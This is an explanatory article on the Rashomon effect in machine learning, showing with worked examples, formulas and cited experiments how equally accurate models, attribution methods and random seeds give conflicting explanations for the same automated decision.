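# The Rashomon effect and the multiplicity of explanations for one automated decision

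## How one automated decision can have several explanations

In machine learning, the Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models with about the same accuracy on one task. Two such models can use different information to reach the same decision about the same person. So when a bank's software turns down a loan application, the explanation depends partly on which of these models the bank deployed. It also depends on the method used to extract the explanation from the model, and sometimes on the random numbers that method drew. The applicant could receive any of several correctly computed explanations, which may name different features as the main cause.

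### From features to a decision

A model here is a function $f$ that takes a row of numbers about a person, the features (income, debts, months since the last missed payment), and returns one number, the score. The lender then applies a rule to the score, such as refusing everyone above a cut-off. To find $f$, a training program searches a class of candidate functions, such as all linear formulas or all decision trees below a certain size, for a function with a small loss on past cases. The loss is a number that measures how far off the predictions are. The deployed model is the particular trained model used to make decisions about real people.

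People can read a short linear formula directly, but not a neural network or a vote among hundreds of decision trees, so researchers have built methods that produce an explanation after the fact. Most of these methods produce a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. Contributions are relative, and many methods measure them against a baseline, which is a reference input or a set of them. The recipient usually sees only the top-k features, the k features with the largest attributions.

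A counterfactual explanation describes a minimal change to an input that would change the prediction (*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, 2026). For example, a rejected applicant might be told, "With 4,000 less in debt, you would have got the loan."

### Where the name comes from

In Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), four people witness the same violent incident and give different accounts of it in court. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, borrowed the film's title to name a problem in his own field. The paper contrasts statisticians who assume that a particular kind of process generated their data with people who treat the process as unknown and care about predictive accuracy. Breiman thought the statisticians were drawing conclusions about nature from fitted models even though many other models fit the data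 about as well.

Breiman's easiest example is a regression with 30 available variables, from which an analyst wants the best five. There are about 140,000 ways to choose them, and generally many of the resulting equations come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman printed three possible equations. No variable appears in all three, and only one ($x_8$) appears in two. He had seen the same thing with other types of model. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. And when he trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time, he found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, each giving a different picture of the data.

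Rudin (2025) notes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman credited this observation to McCullagh and Nelder, who had told statisticians in 1989 to accept that data often support several models almost equally.

Breiman's worry was about science. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, read his argument as a warning against using one model's explanation to draw conclusions about the process that generated the data. A refused applicant, however, is asking about one decision by one deployed model, and it isn't obvious that the warning applies unchanged to that question.

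### Rashomon sets and why they arise

The formal version of Breiman's observation is the Rashomon set. Take a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a loss $L$ measured on some data, and the best model in the class, $f^*$. For a tolerance $\epsilon$, the Rashomon set is

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \},$$

that is, every model in the class whose loss lies within $\epsilon$ of the best. Definitions vary a little. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure the tolerance from a reference model of the analyst's choice, which could be a rule already in use.

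*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends making $\epsilon$ as large as possible while keeping the extra loss small enough to have little or no practical significance. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) gives the example of staying within 1% of the best accuracy, which makes $\epsilon = 0.01$. Marx and colleagues argue against setting $\epsilon$ to zero, because a model that does slightly worse on the training data may well do better in deployment.

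Listing every model that performs nearly as well as the best one is hard. In 2021, *Partial Order in Chaos* called exact computation of this set intractable except for linear models with squared loss. For other models, researchers had to train many and keep the good ones. Algorithms can now also enumerate the set for small decision trees. *Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) cites one such count on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending: over 1,000 trees within 1% of the best, with substantially different structures.

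The simplest reason these sets are large is that features are correlated. Parikh notes that if two predictors have a correlation of about 0.99, models that use mostly one, mostly the other, or various mixtures of the two will all have nearly the same error. Limited data also makes the sets larger, because a small sample can't distinguish models whose true error rates differ only slightly.

Noise is a less obvious cause. Two borrowers can have identical files, and one repays while the other defaults. Rudin describes a chain of consequences: noise makes the measured loss more variable, models then do worse on new data, analysts retreat to simpler model classes to compensate, and in a simpler class a larger fraction of the models are about equally good. She adds that problems without noise, such as recognising a chair in a photograph, may not show the effect to the same extent. (They aren't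 free of it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* counts deep networks for computer vision among the models that have Rashomon sets.)

The problem also arises in flexible model classes. *Partial Order in Chaos* links it especially to classes with a large capacity, meaning classes that can fit many different patterns. This is compatible with Rudin's claim about simple classes, which concerns the *fraction* of a class that performs well. A huge class can contain many good models even if they make up a tiny fraction of it. Neural networks are the standard example. Even with the data, the model class and the settings fixed, a new random seed yields a different trained model, a condition known as underspecification.

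In Parikh's scheme, a larger sample reduces the multiplicity that comes from small samples and noise, but not the multiplicity that comes from unmeasured variables or from a loss with several separate minima. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) put more weight on developers' choices in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a systematic review of the field. Some of these choices are intentional, such as using a simpler model for readability. Others follow convention, and some are arbitrary, such as the random seed. In practice, most are a mixture.

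### Three models and one refused applicant

Suppose a lender has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first is the debt an applicant states on the form, and the second is the debt a credit bureau reports for that applicant, both in some convenient unit. The two are almost always equal in past records, so three models fit those records about equally well: $x_1$ alone, $x_2$ alone, and the average $(x_1+x_2)/2$. Whichever model the lender uses, it refuses anyone who scores above 1.

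An applicant arrives with the values (2, 2). All three models give a score of 2, so the lender refuses the applicant whichever model it has deployed. One way to compute the attributions is to start at a baseline of (0, 0), where every model scores 0, switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time, and record how much the score changes at each switch. Under the model $x_1$, switching the first feature raises the score from 0 to 2 and switching the second does nothing, in either order, so the attributions are (2, 0). Under the average, each switch adds 1, so the attributions are (1, 1).

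| Model | Score of (2, 2) | Attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Score of (2, 0) | Decision on (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | refuse |
| $x_2$ | 2 | (0, 2) | 0 | accept |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 2 | (1, 1) | 1 | accept |

Each pair of attributions is correct for its own model and adds up to 2, the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score. But the stated debts are the entire reason for the refusal under one model, half of it under another, and irrelevant under the third. Real credit models can differ in a similar way.

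The counterfactual explanations also conflict. Under the model $x_1$, the applicant needs to bring the first number down to 1, and the second makes no difference. Under $x_2$, the roles of the two numbers are reversed. An applicant who followed the advice from one model would still be rejected if the lender switched to the other.

More records cannot show which model is better if the two features are equal in every case. If they are equal in *almost* every case, only the exceptions provide evidence, and there may be very few of them.

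The exceptions also reveal a separate problem, shown in the last two columns of the table. One model refuses a loan to an applicant with the values (2, 0), while the other two grant it. When equally accurate models give different predictions for the same person, this is called predictive multiplicity. The applicant at (2, 2) was a case of explanation multiplicity, since the models agreed on the decision and only the explanation changed. Predictive multiplicity has received considerable attention. It appears in 35% of the 80 papers in the review by Ganesh and colleagues, while only about 24% cover any form of multiplicity beyond predictions and explanations.

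### Three sources of explanation multiplicity

Researchers disagree on how much the term "explanation multiplicity" covers. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reserve it for differences between repeated runs of one method on one query, which they separate from disagreement between models or between methods. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* applies it to several explanations of a single fixed model, whether they come from different methods or the same one. In the widest sense, the term means that one decision receives materially different explanations. This multiplicity can be model-induced (another model), method-induced (another explanation method) or run-induced (another run, or another setting, of the same method).

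The two-feature example is model-induced. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) studies the same situation in trained models under the name "decision-basis multiplicity", and cautions that low agreement between attributions is not conclusive evidence that the underlying mechanisms differ. The formulas $x_1$ and $x_2$ are short enough for anyone to see that the models work differently, but with larger models the researcher sees only the attributions.

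Understanding method-induced multiplicity requires knowing the methods, six of which come up often. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of the person's record, collects the model's score for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the attributions.

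SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, an idea from game theory. For any subset $S$ of the features, one keeps the applicant's values on $S$ and fills in the other features from background data. Hwang and colleagues write the average score that results as

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{Z}\left[ f(x_S, Z_{\text{rest}}) \right],$$

where $Z$ is a random row of the background data. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in $v$ when that feature joins a subset, with the average running over all orders in which the features could join. The switching procedure above, averaged over both orders, was exactly this calculation. Shapley values always have the sum property: they add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. Exact computation takes $2^{d-1}$ subsets per feature for $d$ features, which is two subsets when $d = 2$ and more than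 half a million when $d = 20$, so the common general-purpose estimators work from samples.

The other four methods need a model with derivatives, typically a neural network. Plain gradients take the derivative of the score with respect to each feature, which is how fast the score changes as that feature increases slightly. For an image, the derivatives over all the pixels form a saliency map. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. Integrated gradients averages the derivative along a straight line from the baseline to the person's record, then multiplies it by the difference between the feature's values in the record and the baseline. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the input with random noise added.

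On a linear model these methods hardly conflict. For the average $(x_1+x_2)/2$ at (2, 2), plain gradients give (0.5, 0.5) and integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives (1, 1), which differ only in scale. On a nonlinear model the methods can disagree about whether a feature mattered at all. Suppose a score rises by 2 for each unit of $x_1$ until $x_1$ reaches 1, then stays flat at 2. For an applicant with $x_1 = 2$ the slope is zero, so plain gradients and gradient times input both give $x_1$ an attribution of 0. Integrated gradients and SHAP, measured from a baseline of 0, both give it 2. Both results are correct, because the slope at a point and the total change since the baseline are different quantities, but an applicant would see both labelled "contribution".

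Run-induced multiplicity comes mostly from sampling. LIME draws its altered copies at random, SmoothGrad adds random noise, and SHAP usually uses a random sample of background rows. Changing the background distribution makes the estimate noisier and, as Hwang and colleagues stress, also changes the Shapley value being estimated. In the two-feature example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (2, 0) changes the averaging model's attributions for the same applicant from (1, 1) to (0, 1).

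### Measuring the disagreement

A common measure is the overlap of top-k features, which is the number of features that two top-k lists share, divided by k. Two top-3 lists with one feature in common have an overlap of one third. Hwang and colleagues use the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. For the same two lists, it is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. Both measures ignore the order within the lists and depend heavily on k. For example, the attributions (2, 0) and (0, 2) have zero overlap at k = 1 but complete overlap at k = 2, because there are only two features.

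Sign agreement is stricter because it counts a shared feature only if it pushes the score in the same direction in both explanations. If age raises the risk score in one explanation and lowers it in the other, age appears in both lists but does not count toward sign agreement.

Ambiguity, a measure of predictive multiplicity, is the share of people on whom at least two models in the Rashomon set disagree. Marx and colleagues define it by comparing every model in the set with one chosen classifier. This gives the same number if the chosen classifier is in the set, because when two models disagree about a person, at least one of them must also disagree with that classifier. They give a toy case with 100 data points in four groups of 25, and four linear classifiers that each get a different group wrong. All four are 75% accurate, which is the best a linear classifier can do on those points,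 and the ambiguity is 100%. On the COMPAS data, they found that the choice of model affected the predictions for 44% of people, and that a single model only 1% less accurate than the best one reversed the prediction for over 17%.

Low ambiguity does not guarantee that explanations agree. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ for one applicant in a hundred, the ambiguity over the lender's three models is at most 1%, but the three attributions conflict for every applicant all three models refuse.

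## Credit applicants scored by equally accurate models

In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) tested whether the conflict in the two-feature example also arises in models trained on real credit and insurance records. They asked how often the explanation given to an applicant would change if the lender replaced its model with another that performs about equally well.

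Brunet and colleagues introduced the term "explanatory multiplicity" with this experiment, and later work mostly takes their result as given. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) tries to reduce the inconsistency by combining models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) still cites Brunet and colleagues for the claim that equally accurate models can give contradictory attributions for one input.

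### The design

All three datasets are public. The bad outcome is a missed payment in UCI Credit Card, a serious delinquency in Give Me Some Credit, and an insurance claim in Porto Seguro's Safe Driver Prediction. Brunet and colleagues used three classes of model: logistic regression (a linear formula whose output is turned into a probability), ordinary neural networks, and a newer type of neural network designed for tables. For each dataset, they trained 408 configurations (a model class with particular settings) with three random seeds each, which gave 1,224 models.

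They then formed two sets of roughly interchangeable models. The first contains the 36 models with the best validation scores, about the top 3%, regardless of class or settings. (The score was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random bad case as riskier than a random good one.) For the second, they took the configuration with the best average score and trained it 100 more times on the same data, changing only the seed. The seed controlled both the network's initial weights and the order of the training records, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

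The 36 best models were selected by rank rather than by a tolerance $\epsilon$, so they are not quite a Rashomon set in the formal sense. They also were not all trained and scored on the same records, because the seed determined that split too during the search. Some of the variation among the 36 therefore comes from differences in training data, and not only from the choice of model class and settings.

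For each model in both sets, Brunet and colleagues estimated Shapley values for 1,000 people excluded from the training data, using two baselines, the average applicant and a sample of 100 background rows. They reused the same random samples for every model, so two models with identical outputs everywhere would get identical explanations, and the disagreement they measured is therefore model-induced.

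They used two main metrics. *Signed top-k disagreement* occurs when two explanations' top-k lists don't contain the same features with the same signs, ignoring order and size. *Sign contradiction* occurs when any feature in the top k of either explanation raises the predicted risk in one and lowers it in the other.

The paper illustrates the first metric with a four-feature example. Explanation A has the attributions (0.4, 0.7, −0.9, −0.1), and explanation B has (−0.5, 0.8, −0.7, 0.3). At k = 1 they disagree, because the largest attribution by magnitude belongs to the third feature in A and the second in B, but their signs don't contradict each other. At k = 2 they agree, because both have the second and third features as their top two, with matching signs. At k = 3 the top features also include the first, which raises the risk in A and lowers it in B, so the explanations both disagree and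 contradict each other.

For each person, the researchers averaged these yes-or-no results over every pair of models (630 pairs for the 36 best models and 4,950 for the 100 reseeded copies). The average estimates the probability that the person's explanation would change if the lender switched to another model in the set.

### How often the explanation changed

Averaged over the 1,000 people in each dataset, the results were as follows (all in %).

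| Dataset | Baseline | Top-3 disagreement, 36 best models | Top-3 disagreement, 100 reseeded copies | Top-5 contradiction, 36 best models | Top-5 contradiction, 100 reseeded copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | average applicant | 83.5 | 72.1 | 62.7 | 20.1 |
| UCI Credit Card | background rows | 79.4 | 51.1 | 54.9 | 9.3 |
| Give Me Some Credit | average applicant | 66.9 | 54.1 | 19.5 | 13.5 |
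| Give Me Some Credit | background rows | 59.9 | 35.6 | 29.0 | 10.4 |
| Safe Driver | average applicant | 78.4 | 48.1 | 34.2 | 2.5 |
| Safe Driver | background rows | 76.6 | 43.4 | 23.6 | 0.6 |

Top-3 disagreement ranges from 35.6% to 83.5% and exceeds 50% in nine of the 12 settings. I would not give much weight to the exact level, because the metric counts the whole list as different even if the only change is that nearly tied third and fourth features trade places.

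Contradictions between explanations are harder to excuse. On the credit card data, switching between two of the 36 best models had a 62.7% chance of reversing the direction of at least one top-5 feature, with the average applicant as the baseline. For the reseeded Safe Driver models, with background rows as the baseline, the chance was 0.6%. These rates differ so much that a lender has to measure the problem on its own data and models.

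The gap between the two sets also varies a lot. Contradictions were 1.4 times as common among the 36 best models as among the reseeded copies in one setting (Give Me Some Credit, average applicant), and almost 40 times as common in another (Safe Driver, background rows). Fixing the model class and its settings in advance always reduced contradictions, but sometimes not by much.

Top-3 disagreement also depended on the baseline. It was higher with the average applicant than with background rows in all six comparisons. Brunet and colleagues don't explain this. One guess is that the average applicant isn't a possible person, since averaging turns yes-or-no features into fractions, and the training data do little to constrain how a model scores such a record.

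They also plotted the explanations for one credit card customer whose sign agreement was at the 10th percentile. The feature pay_2 was among the top five reasons under some reseeded models and had the opposite effect under others, although the models gave this customer similar risk scores.

### When an attribution can change sign

For linear models, we can work out exactly when this kind of reversal can happen. Brunet and colleagues analyse ridge regression, a linear formula $f(x) = \theta^\top x$ fitted by minimising the average squared error plus a penalty $\alpha$ times the sum of the squared coefficients. If each feature is measured as its difference from the average, and the average applicant is the baseline, the Shapley value of feature $k$ is $\theta_k x_k$. The applicant's $x_k$ is fixed, so the attribution changes sign exactly when the coefficient does.

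Let $\theta^*$ be the best coefficients, and let $\delta = \theta - \theta^*$ be a change to them. The loss is quadratic, and its slope at $\theta^*$ is zero, so the extra loss from the change is exactly

$$L(\theta) - L(\theta^*) = \delta^\top (\Sigma + \alpha I)\,\delta,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features and $I$ is the identity matrix. The Rashomon set contains every $\theta$ for which this quantity is at most $\epsilon$. Geometrically, that is an ellipsoid centred on $\theta^*$.

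If the features are independent, the axes of the ellipsoid line up with the coefficients, and each coefficient can move by at most

$$|\delta_k| \le \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma_k^2 + \alpha}},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of feature $k$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, unit variance and no penalty, the half-width of the interval is 0.10.

Now suppose two features have unit variance and correlation $\rho$, again with no penalty. The extra loss from changing their coefficients is

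$$\delta_1^2 + 2\rho\,\delta_1\delta_2 + \delta_2^2.$$

To find out how far the first coefficient can move, let the second one compensate as well as it can. For a given $\delta_1$, the cheapest choice is $\delta_2 = -\rho\,\delta_1$, which leaves an extra loss of $(1-\rho^2)\,\delta_1^2$. So

$$|\delta_1| \le \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

The half-width is 0.23 at $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.71 at $\rho = 0.99$. As in the two-feature example, weight is only shifting between near-duplicate features.

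For example, a coefficient whose best value is 0.15 ranges from 0.05 to 0.25 over the Rashomon set if its feature is independent of the others, so the attribution has the same sign in every model. If the feature has a correlation of 0.9 with another, the coefficient ranges from −0.08 to 0.38. An applicant two units above average on that feature could receive any attribution from −0.16 to 0.76, depending on the model.

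Brunet and colleagues point out that an independent feature is a candidate for sign reversal if its variance is low and its best coefficient is near zero. Without a penalty, these two conditions reduce to one condition on the product $|\theta_k^*|\,\sigma_k$, because changing a feature's units rescales its coefficient and the interval by the same factor. The product is roughly the size of the feature's typical contribution, and an independent feature can change sign only if the product is below $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, or 0.1 here. Such a feature would rarely rank among any applicant's top five. A correlated feature can contribute much more and still change sign, so correlation is the more worrying cause of sign reversal.

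A penalty makes the interval narrower. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the half-width for the feature correlated at 0.9 falls from 0.23 to 0.17.

None of this algebra carries over directly to neural networks, so Brunet and colleagues used experiments. *Partial Order in Chaos* gives a small example in which the right answer is known. Five networks were trained on data generated from a formula that treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ identically, with a correlation of 0.75 between the two. All five had small errors (0.47 to 0.62, against a standard deviation of 4.91 in the target). At a point where $x_1 = x_2$, the two features should have received equal attributions, but four networks ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$ and one ranked $x_1$ above $x_2$. The network that disagreed with the other four had the second-lowest error, so there was no good reason to dismiss it.

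### Stable predictions with unstable explanations

If equally accurate models give an applicant about the same risk score, their explanations for that score might also be trustworthy. The lender would then only need to worry about applicants whose scores differ between models.

Brunet and colleagues set the threshold so that half of the applicants were accepted. Two models from the same set then made different decisions on 4.35% to 12.7% of people, depending on the setting. The top-3 lists differed far more often. Differing lists could still warn of differing decisions if both occurred for the same people, so the researchers also checked person by person.

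They measured disagreement about a prediction by its epistemic uncertainty, which is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, from 0 bits for a certain outcome to 1 bit for a 50% chance. If two models both predict a 50% risk, the epistemic uncertainty is zero because they agree, even though both predictions are uncertain. If one predicts 10% and the other 90%, it is about 0.53 bits.

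They then computed the rank correlation between this uncertainty and the sign agreement of the top-5 features. If uncertain predictions reliably signalled unstable explanations, the correlation would be strongly negative. It ranged from −0.17 to 0.23 on the UCI Credit Card and Safe Driver data, which is effectively no correlation, and from −0.34 to −0.58 on Give Me Some Credit. Uncertainty is therefore sometimes a useful signal, but a lender would need to check that it works on its own data before relying on it.

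Models can agree on a prediction but differ in their explanations because a prediction depends on the model's output at one point, while an explanation depends on how the output changes around that point or along the path from a baseline. Two models can give the same output at a point but have different slopes there. Brunet and colleagues trained 200 small networks on artificial two-dimensional data and kept the best 3%, all with validation accuracies between 93.3% and 93.6%. At one point they mark, these networks agree closely on the prediction, but their gradients point in very different directions. The nearest decision boundary, and therefore the counterfactual explanation, can also differ between models even when their predictions and gradients at a point match.

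In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found the same combination of stable predictions and unstable reasons in much simpler models. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess inmates' risk of reoffending. Using records of about 17,500 releases, they built scoring formulas with whole-number weights and collected 78 that had similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. Two formulas drawn at random gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time, and nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78. Most disagreements were about people near the threshold.

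Similar accuracy alone would not have guaranteed this much agreement. Singh and Castillo prove a lower bound on the average agreement within any set of models, given their average error. If a large number of models each misclassify 30% of people, the bound allows average agreement as low as about 58%. The observed agreement was much higher because the models mostly misclassified the same people.

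Yet the weights differed widely from formula to formula. Singh and Castillo didn't compute attributions, but in a linear score each feature's attribution is its weight times its distance from the baseline, so the attributions must differ as well. The researchers allowed no negative weights, so that a worse record could never lower someone's score. As a result, no feature can raise a person's risk under one formula and lower it under another, but the main reason for the score can still change from one formula to the next.

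When the formulas disagree about an inmate, Singh and Castillo propose using the one that gives the lowest risk score. Each assessment would still come from a single readable formula, but two inmates might have their scores explained by different formulas.

### When the tuning grid determines the explanation

So far, the models have differed in their seeds, their settings or their class. A lender that chooses a kind of model unaffected by the seed still has to choose its settings. Logistic regression with a squared penalty on its coefficients, for example, has exactly one best set of coefficients for given data and a given penalty strength, but someone has to choose that strength. Developers usually do this by trying a list of values, called a hyperparameter grid, and comparing the results.

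In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2025) examined how this choice affects explanations. The paper is a single-author preprint from December 2025, and the gene experiments come from a 2026 revision. Bensmail discloses UK patent applications covering the method.

The task was to distinguish tumour samples from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes. Bensmail randomly divided the patients into training and test sets 100 times, and for each division fitted logistic regressions with 100 penalty strengths spread over six orders of magnitude, giving 10,000 models. All the models within a division used the same patients, so only the penalty could make them differ. Bensmail averaged each model's LIME and SHAP attributions over 200 borderline patients. These averages describe a model's behaviour across a group, and explanations for individual patients could vary more or less.

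Accuracy was about 98.4% overall, and models with strong penalties were only 0.21 percentage points more accurate than those with weak penalties. The two groups gave the same prediction 98.97% of the time. But the lists of the 50 most important genes at the two extremes of the penalty range shared only about 34 genes. HMGCS2 was in the strong-penalty top 50 in 73 of the 100 divisions and never in the weak-penalty top 50. CCK was in the strong-penalty list in 2 divisions and the weak-penalty list in 87. The list changed gradually between the two extremes.

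Bensmail then simulated 50 researchers who each try a grid of ten penalty strengths on ten divisions of the data, average the explanations, and report the top 50 genes. Each simulated researcher did this twice with the same data, once with the grid centred on strong penalties and once on weak ones. The average accuracies differed by 0.06 points. Twelve genes characteristic of weak penalties appeared in none of the 50 strong-penalty reports, but each appeared in roughly 40% to 100% of the weak-penalty reports. When Bensmail moved the grid to seven positions, its centre predicted which fitted model the report would most resemble, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

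This could greatly affect which genes are chosen for laboratory work. Suppose the two researchers each set aside the 25 genes that appear under every penalty, then pick ten others to study in the laboratory. Their shortlists would share 2.4 genes on average. Readers would have no way of knowing this, because papers tend to report the grid as a technical detail, if at all.

A lender normally deploys one model and doesn't average explanations over a grid, but the same gradual change would still affect it through that model's penalty strength. The default grid in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, covers both strong and weak penalties in this sense. Bensmail did not measure how often an ordinary selection procedure would choose each kind, so it is unclear how much this affects deployed systems.

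The cause isn't settled either. Correlation between genes is the obvious candidate, given the ridge calculation. Duplicating an informative signal in artificial data produced several explanations, and compressing the real data into uncorrelated components made the differences disappear. But compression also discards most of the information in the data and replaces the genes with mixtures of genes, so Bensmail treats this as consistent with correlation but not proof of it.

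Another experiment varied the patients. Bensmail reconstructed a published method for predicting which tumours resist radiation and refitted it on 20 random samples drawn from 915 tumours, with over 22,000 genes. Two refits shared about nine of their top 50 genes. They still shared only about ten when their predictions were explained for the same 40 patients, whereas the lists from one refit for two separate groups of 40 shared about 47, so differences between the patients being explained don't account for the low overlap. This is the most dramatic result in the paper, but it is weaker evidence about equally accurate models because the AUROC of the refits ranged from 0.745 to 0.883. Each refit had its own test patients, so it's hard to tell how much of that range reflects real differences in quality.

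Some models gave similar explanations across training runs. Bensmail also trained boosted trees (a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it) on the original tumour task, 100 times for each division of the data, changing only the seed. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of attributions point in the same direction, the average similarity was 0.98 with SHAP and 0.94 with LIME. Explanations from a deep network trained with different seeds were also mostly similar. With SHAP, about three runs in 100 gave attributions that pointed the opposite way in most divisions of the data, but this did not happen with LIME. The reversal may not reflect any difference in how those networks classify patients, because SHAP was used to explain a raw score. Adding the same amount to the raw scores for both classes leaves every probability unchanged but can alter the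 attributions.

This lower disagreement is compatible with the high disagreement among the reseeded models in the credit data. Bensmail compared whole sets of 1,000 attributions after averaging over 200 patients, which smooths out individual differences. Brunet and colleagues compared the top few features for one person at a time, and a small change in the attributions can alter a list of three.

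## Neural networks retrained with different random seeds

The reseeded credit models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training records, so that experiment couldn't show which of the two had changed the explanations. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues vary these sources of randomness one at a time in their preprint *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, using images as well as tables. Images add a difficulty, because some explanation methods produce nearly the same picture whether or not the network has learned anything.

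### What a seed controls

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and, in most modern networks, replaces a negative sum with zero. Training starts from random weights. For each small batch of records, the program calculates how the loss changes with each weight and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It usually shuffles the records before each pass through the data. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each step (half in Apicella and colleagues' experiments) so that the network can't depend on any single unit.

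The seed is the number that starts the random number generator. A single seed can determine the starting weights, the shuffling of the training data and the dropout, or the programmer can set a separate seed for each.

Networks with different weights can compute the same function. If two units in a layer swap places and keep their connections, the list of weights changes but every output stays the same. Training can also end at different functions. For example, the lender's two debts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equal in all past records. If a linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ has to learn a target equal to the debt, the loss has the same slope in both weights, so each training step moves them by the same amount. The difference $w_1 - w_2$ therefore keeps its random starting value, and training only adjusts the sum until it reaches 1.

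A run whose weights start at (0.8, 0) ends at (0.9, 0.1), and a run that starts at (0, 0.8) ends at (0.1, 0.9). Both models fit the past records perfectly. With a baseline of (0, 0), the first model's attributions for the applicant at (2, 2) are (1.8, 0.2), and the second model's are (0.2, 1.8). Shuffling the records does not change this result, because every training step preserves the difference between the two weights.

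### How to compute and compare saliency maps

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. To make a plain-gradient map, the computer runs the picture through the network to get a score for each class, picks one class, and works backwards through the layers with the chain rule to find the derivative of that class's score with respect to each number.

Apicella and colleagues use plain gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation. Occlusion covers part of the input and records how far the score falls. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score, divides it among the units of the layer below according to how much each contributed, and repeats this down to the input.

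They compare two maps by their top-k overlap, with k set to 5%, 10%, 20% or 25% of the features. Two random lists of k features would share k/d of their entries on average, where d is the total number of features. So when k is 10% of the features, an overlap of about 10% is no more than expected by chance.

Rank correlation uses the whole map. It orders the pixels in each map by attribution and measures how well the two orders match, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Taking absolute values before ranking can change the result from −1 to 1, as it does for the maps (4, −3, 2, −1) and (−4, 3, −2, 1).

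### One source of randomness at a time

Apicella and colleagues trained small networks with two hidden layers on the three tabular datasets: recordings of spoken letters (ISOLET, with 617 features), handwritten digits reduced to 64 features, and artificial waveforms with 21 features. For the image datasets, they used ResNet-20, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture. These datasets are Fashion-MNIST, which has grey pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs of ten kinds of object.

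For each dataset, they trained four pools of 100 networks. The networks in the first pool differed only in their starting weights, those in the second only in the order of the data, those in the third only in dropout, and those in the fourth in all three. They repeated this with four batch sizes, for a total of 8,000 networks across all datasets. From each pool they kept the networks whose test accuracy was within a tolerance of the best, trying ten tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

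They compared attributions only where two networks predicted the same class for the same input. An attribution explains the score of one class, so if one network called a picture "cat" and the other called it "dog", their attributions would differ simply because they explained the scores of different classes.

The pools had these test accuracies at a batch size of 32 (mean and standard deviation, in %):

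| Dataset | Starting weights vary | Data order varies | Dropout varies | All three vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISOLET | 86.2 ± 1.6 | 86.4 ± 1.2 | 86.3 ± 0.9 | 86.4 ± 1.5 |
| Handwritten digits | 95.4 ± 0.6 | 95.8 ± 0.3 | 95.8 ± 0.3 | 95.4 ± 0.6 |
| Waveform | 84.5 ± 1.3 | 83.2 ± 1.2 | 83.2 ± 1.0 | 84.3 ± 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.7 ± 0.3 | 86.6 ± 0.3 | 86.8 ± 0.3 | 86.7 ± 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.0 ± 0.2 | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 93.1 ± 0.2 |

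On the tabular data, attribution overlap was generally lowest between networks with different starting weights. Overlap was higher between networks that differed only in data order or dropout. When all three sources varied, as they do in ordinary training, it was about as low as when only the starting weights varied. The pattern was similar for all four attribution methods. Ambiguity was also highest when the starting weights varied. So on these datasets, the starting weights seem to account for most of the disagreement.

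A weakness of the comparison is that every network in the data-order and dropout pools started from the same weights, produced by seed 0. Another starting point might have led to more or less variation. The starting point may matter, since in the Waveform row both of these pools average about a point below the pools with varied weights.

On images, the sources of randomness were harder to tell apart. Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 and was typically below 20% on Fashion-MNIST. Ambiguity can be high even when most predictions match, because an image counts as ambiguous if even one network out of as many as 100 gives a different prediction.

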